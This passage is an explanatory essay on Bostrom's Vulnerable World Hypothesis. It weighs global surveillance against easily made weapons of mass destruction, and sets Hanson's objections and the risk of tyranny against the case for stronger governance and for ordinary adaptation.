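If the 8,200 attackers in the world of easy nukes acted at a steady rate over ten years, they would destroy 300 cities in less than five months. For the pathogen in "moderately easy bio-doom", assume that the risk of release stays constant over time and that there is an even chance of a release within three years. A society that needed ten years to build its defences would then have about a 10 per cent chance of lasting until they were ready. One that could switch on an existing system in a year would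 have a 79 per cent chance.

Less destructive weapons at least give more warning. The loss of a few cities would convince nearly everyone that easy nukes were a serious danger, while thousands of cities were still left to protect. A pathogen that could kill billions might give no such warning before it was too late. Bostrom fears that people may never be willing to take strong precautions without undeniable evidence.

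Clear evidence might not be enough either, because governments also have to agree on a response. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet the world spent more than $10 trillion on nuclear weapons and achieved only limited disarmament. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a more encouraging example. But Bostrom expects a black ball to be harder to deal with if states gain more from using it or from staying out of an agreement.

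With bio-doom, every country would have to monitor its citizens. Bostrom compares a state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. A sufficiently dominant superpower could also impose the necessary controls on everyone else. Bostrom says this would be enough for stabilisation in theory, but he does not claim that it would be legitimate.

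For these reasons, he considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", since a future government would only have to switch the system on.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson (2018), who proposed the Great Filter, replied to Bostrom in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He pointed out that Bostrom had looked for new advantages of stronger governance but said almost nothing about its drawbacks, on the grounds that they were already well known. Hanson thinks anyone who looks for new advantages should look just as hard for new drawbacks.

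He also doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. He had not seen anyone produce a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or hacking, though many people in the technology industry said there was one. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than 2,000 years earlier. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors. Sandberg found that nuclear weapons and AK-47s had about the same theoretical lethality per dollar, and that the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

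The lack of a trend is good evidence against the idea that the danger is growing steadily, but weaker evidence against a black ball, which could arrive suddenly. For example, no one could have predicted the atomic bomb from a graph of every weapon in use by 1933.

It is also unclear whether a flat line means that individuals have gained little destructive power or that society has become better at containing it. Nielsen suggests the second. Violence between people has declined over the past four centuries even as technology made individuals more powerful, and he credits institutions that got better at providing safety. If he is right, ordinary adaptation has worked well so far, but the weapons it dealt with left time to adapt.

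Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". Stronger governance would save the world in some unlikely but extreme scenarios and ruin it in others, and weighing one set against the other may be very hard. He thinks existing governments handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and cites their response to speculative dangers from nanotechnology. His own priority is to make governance work better, so that people get more of its benefits and fewer of its drawbacks.

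### Dangers that stronger states would add

Bostrom accepts that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority impose its views. A world government would also be a single point of failure, because if a harmful ideology captured it, no rival country would be left to show a better way.

According to Econlib (2005), a totalitarian state can outlast its founder only if his successors remain loyal to the system. While free countries exist, the state must either expose those successors to outside influences or fall behind. World government would remove that pressure, so the article calls movement towards it the great political danger. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson worries that a world government might decay or stop people from settling other planets. His greatest fear now is a competent world government with bad values.

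*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that Bostrom's remedy, a state powerful enough to control everyone, would probably increase existential risk. Such a state would have to keep its power, so it would crush dissent and discourage any invention that might help its rivals. It would want nuclear weapons and advanced AI for itself, and might look for technologies that could destroy civilisation in order to strengthen its hold. It could also fall under the control of a narrow group. The essay adds that governments already have the power to solve simpler problems, such as wasteful farm subsidies, but often choose to make them worse.

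The historical evidence for this is strong up to a point. States have killed far more people than terrorists have, often within their own borders, although according to the essay no such episode killed 15 per cent of the world's population. The essay's guess is that at least 15 per cent of people would resist a global surveillance state, and that executing dissenters could itself be a catastrophe. But a government that could watch everyone might not need to kill most of its opponents.

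Bostrom considers a similar danger in a note. Rulers with automated police and robots to replace human workers might kill much of their own population without fear of revolt or economic collapse. He classes this as a special case of Type-2a, in which powerful actors have incentives to cause devastation. He adds that the same machines would often give rulers less reason to kill, because their power would be secure and a small share of a much larger economy could support everyone. A remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities could still make a Type-2a catastrophe more likely.

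Technical safeguards might reduce this risk. Bostrom suggests a system that works only when several independent bodies agree, and that reveals only the information each decision requires. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests using AI monitors and wiping their memories. Both ideas would make abuse harder, but a government that controlled the system might later remove the safeguards.

Weak government can also harm people. IEET's *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* argues that even the worst of Stalin's rule affected the average person less than living without a government in Somalia. People caught in the nuclear civil wars of Bostrom's pessimistic branch might well prefer a harsh state. But the comparison with Somalia concerns average hardship over a limited period, while Econlib's fear is of a permanent tyranny.

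The balance between these dangers depends largely on how likely a black ball is. Suppose surveillance would cut the chance of devastation from 95 to 5 per cent if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and would make no difference if it is false. Suppose also that permanent tyranny and devastation are equally bad. Surveillance is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of tyranny by less than 0.9 times the probability that the hypothesis is true. That limit is 45 percentage points for someone who gives the hypothesis a 50 per cent chance, and 4.5 points for someone who gives it a 5 per cent chance.

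### What Bostrom recommends

Several readers of the essay replied that it blames Bostrom for a proposal he only analyses. Bostrom does not say that the world needs total surveillance now, or that even a small chance of a black ball would justify it. When he writes that no state could be allowed to opt out of monitoring its citizens, he is discussing a biological weapon that could kill billions in a single malicious use. He says only that the hypothesis gives a reason for surveillance, which other reasons may outweigh, and he reaches no overall verdict.

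Other vulnerabilities call for different responses. In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, governments can punish polluters afterwards, because emissions take a long time to become dangerous. In his "safe first strike" scenario, domestic surveillance might make matters worse by strengthening the states that threaten each other. He suggests starting with limited steps, such as background checks in certain laboratories, better tracking of dangerous materials and earlier detection of disease outbreaks.

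The critics' reading is still understandable. In his summary for policymakers, Bostrom writes that a general capacity to deal with black balls that empower individuals "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", and that in some scenarios this system would have to exist before the invention. His claim is conditional, though, because a society may decide to protect itself against only some of the possible dangers.

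The essay's author conceded some loose wording but still argued that surveillance would be unnecessary even against a pathogen that could kill billions, because good vaccines or masks would also work. If those defences would be ready in time under ordinary institutions, the pathogen is not a Type-1 vulnerability. If they would arrive late, the world is vulnerable until they do, and surveillance might be needed only until then. The essay's warning that states rarely give up surveillance powers applies most directly to this case.

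### When ordinary adaptation is enough

A society in the semi-anarchic default condition can still use ordinary police work, licences, vaccination, evacuation and quarantine. If these would keep the harm below the threshold for devastation, the technology is not a black ball, no matter how many people could use it to kill. Moderately easy nukes are probably not a black ball, since the police would have a year to find each team.

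A technology is a black ball under Bostrom's definition if preventing devastation would require unprecedented policing or global governance. It remains one even if every government builds the necessary system in time and nobody ever dies in an attack, because "by default" in the definition refers to what would have happened without that system.

Adapting to the attacks must also not devastate the society. If people could escape them only by moving to scattered villages and giving up electricity for good, that would probably count as devastation, and easy nukes would still be a black ball.
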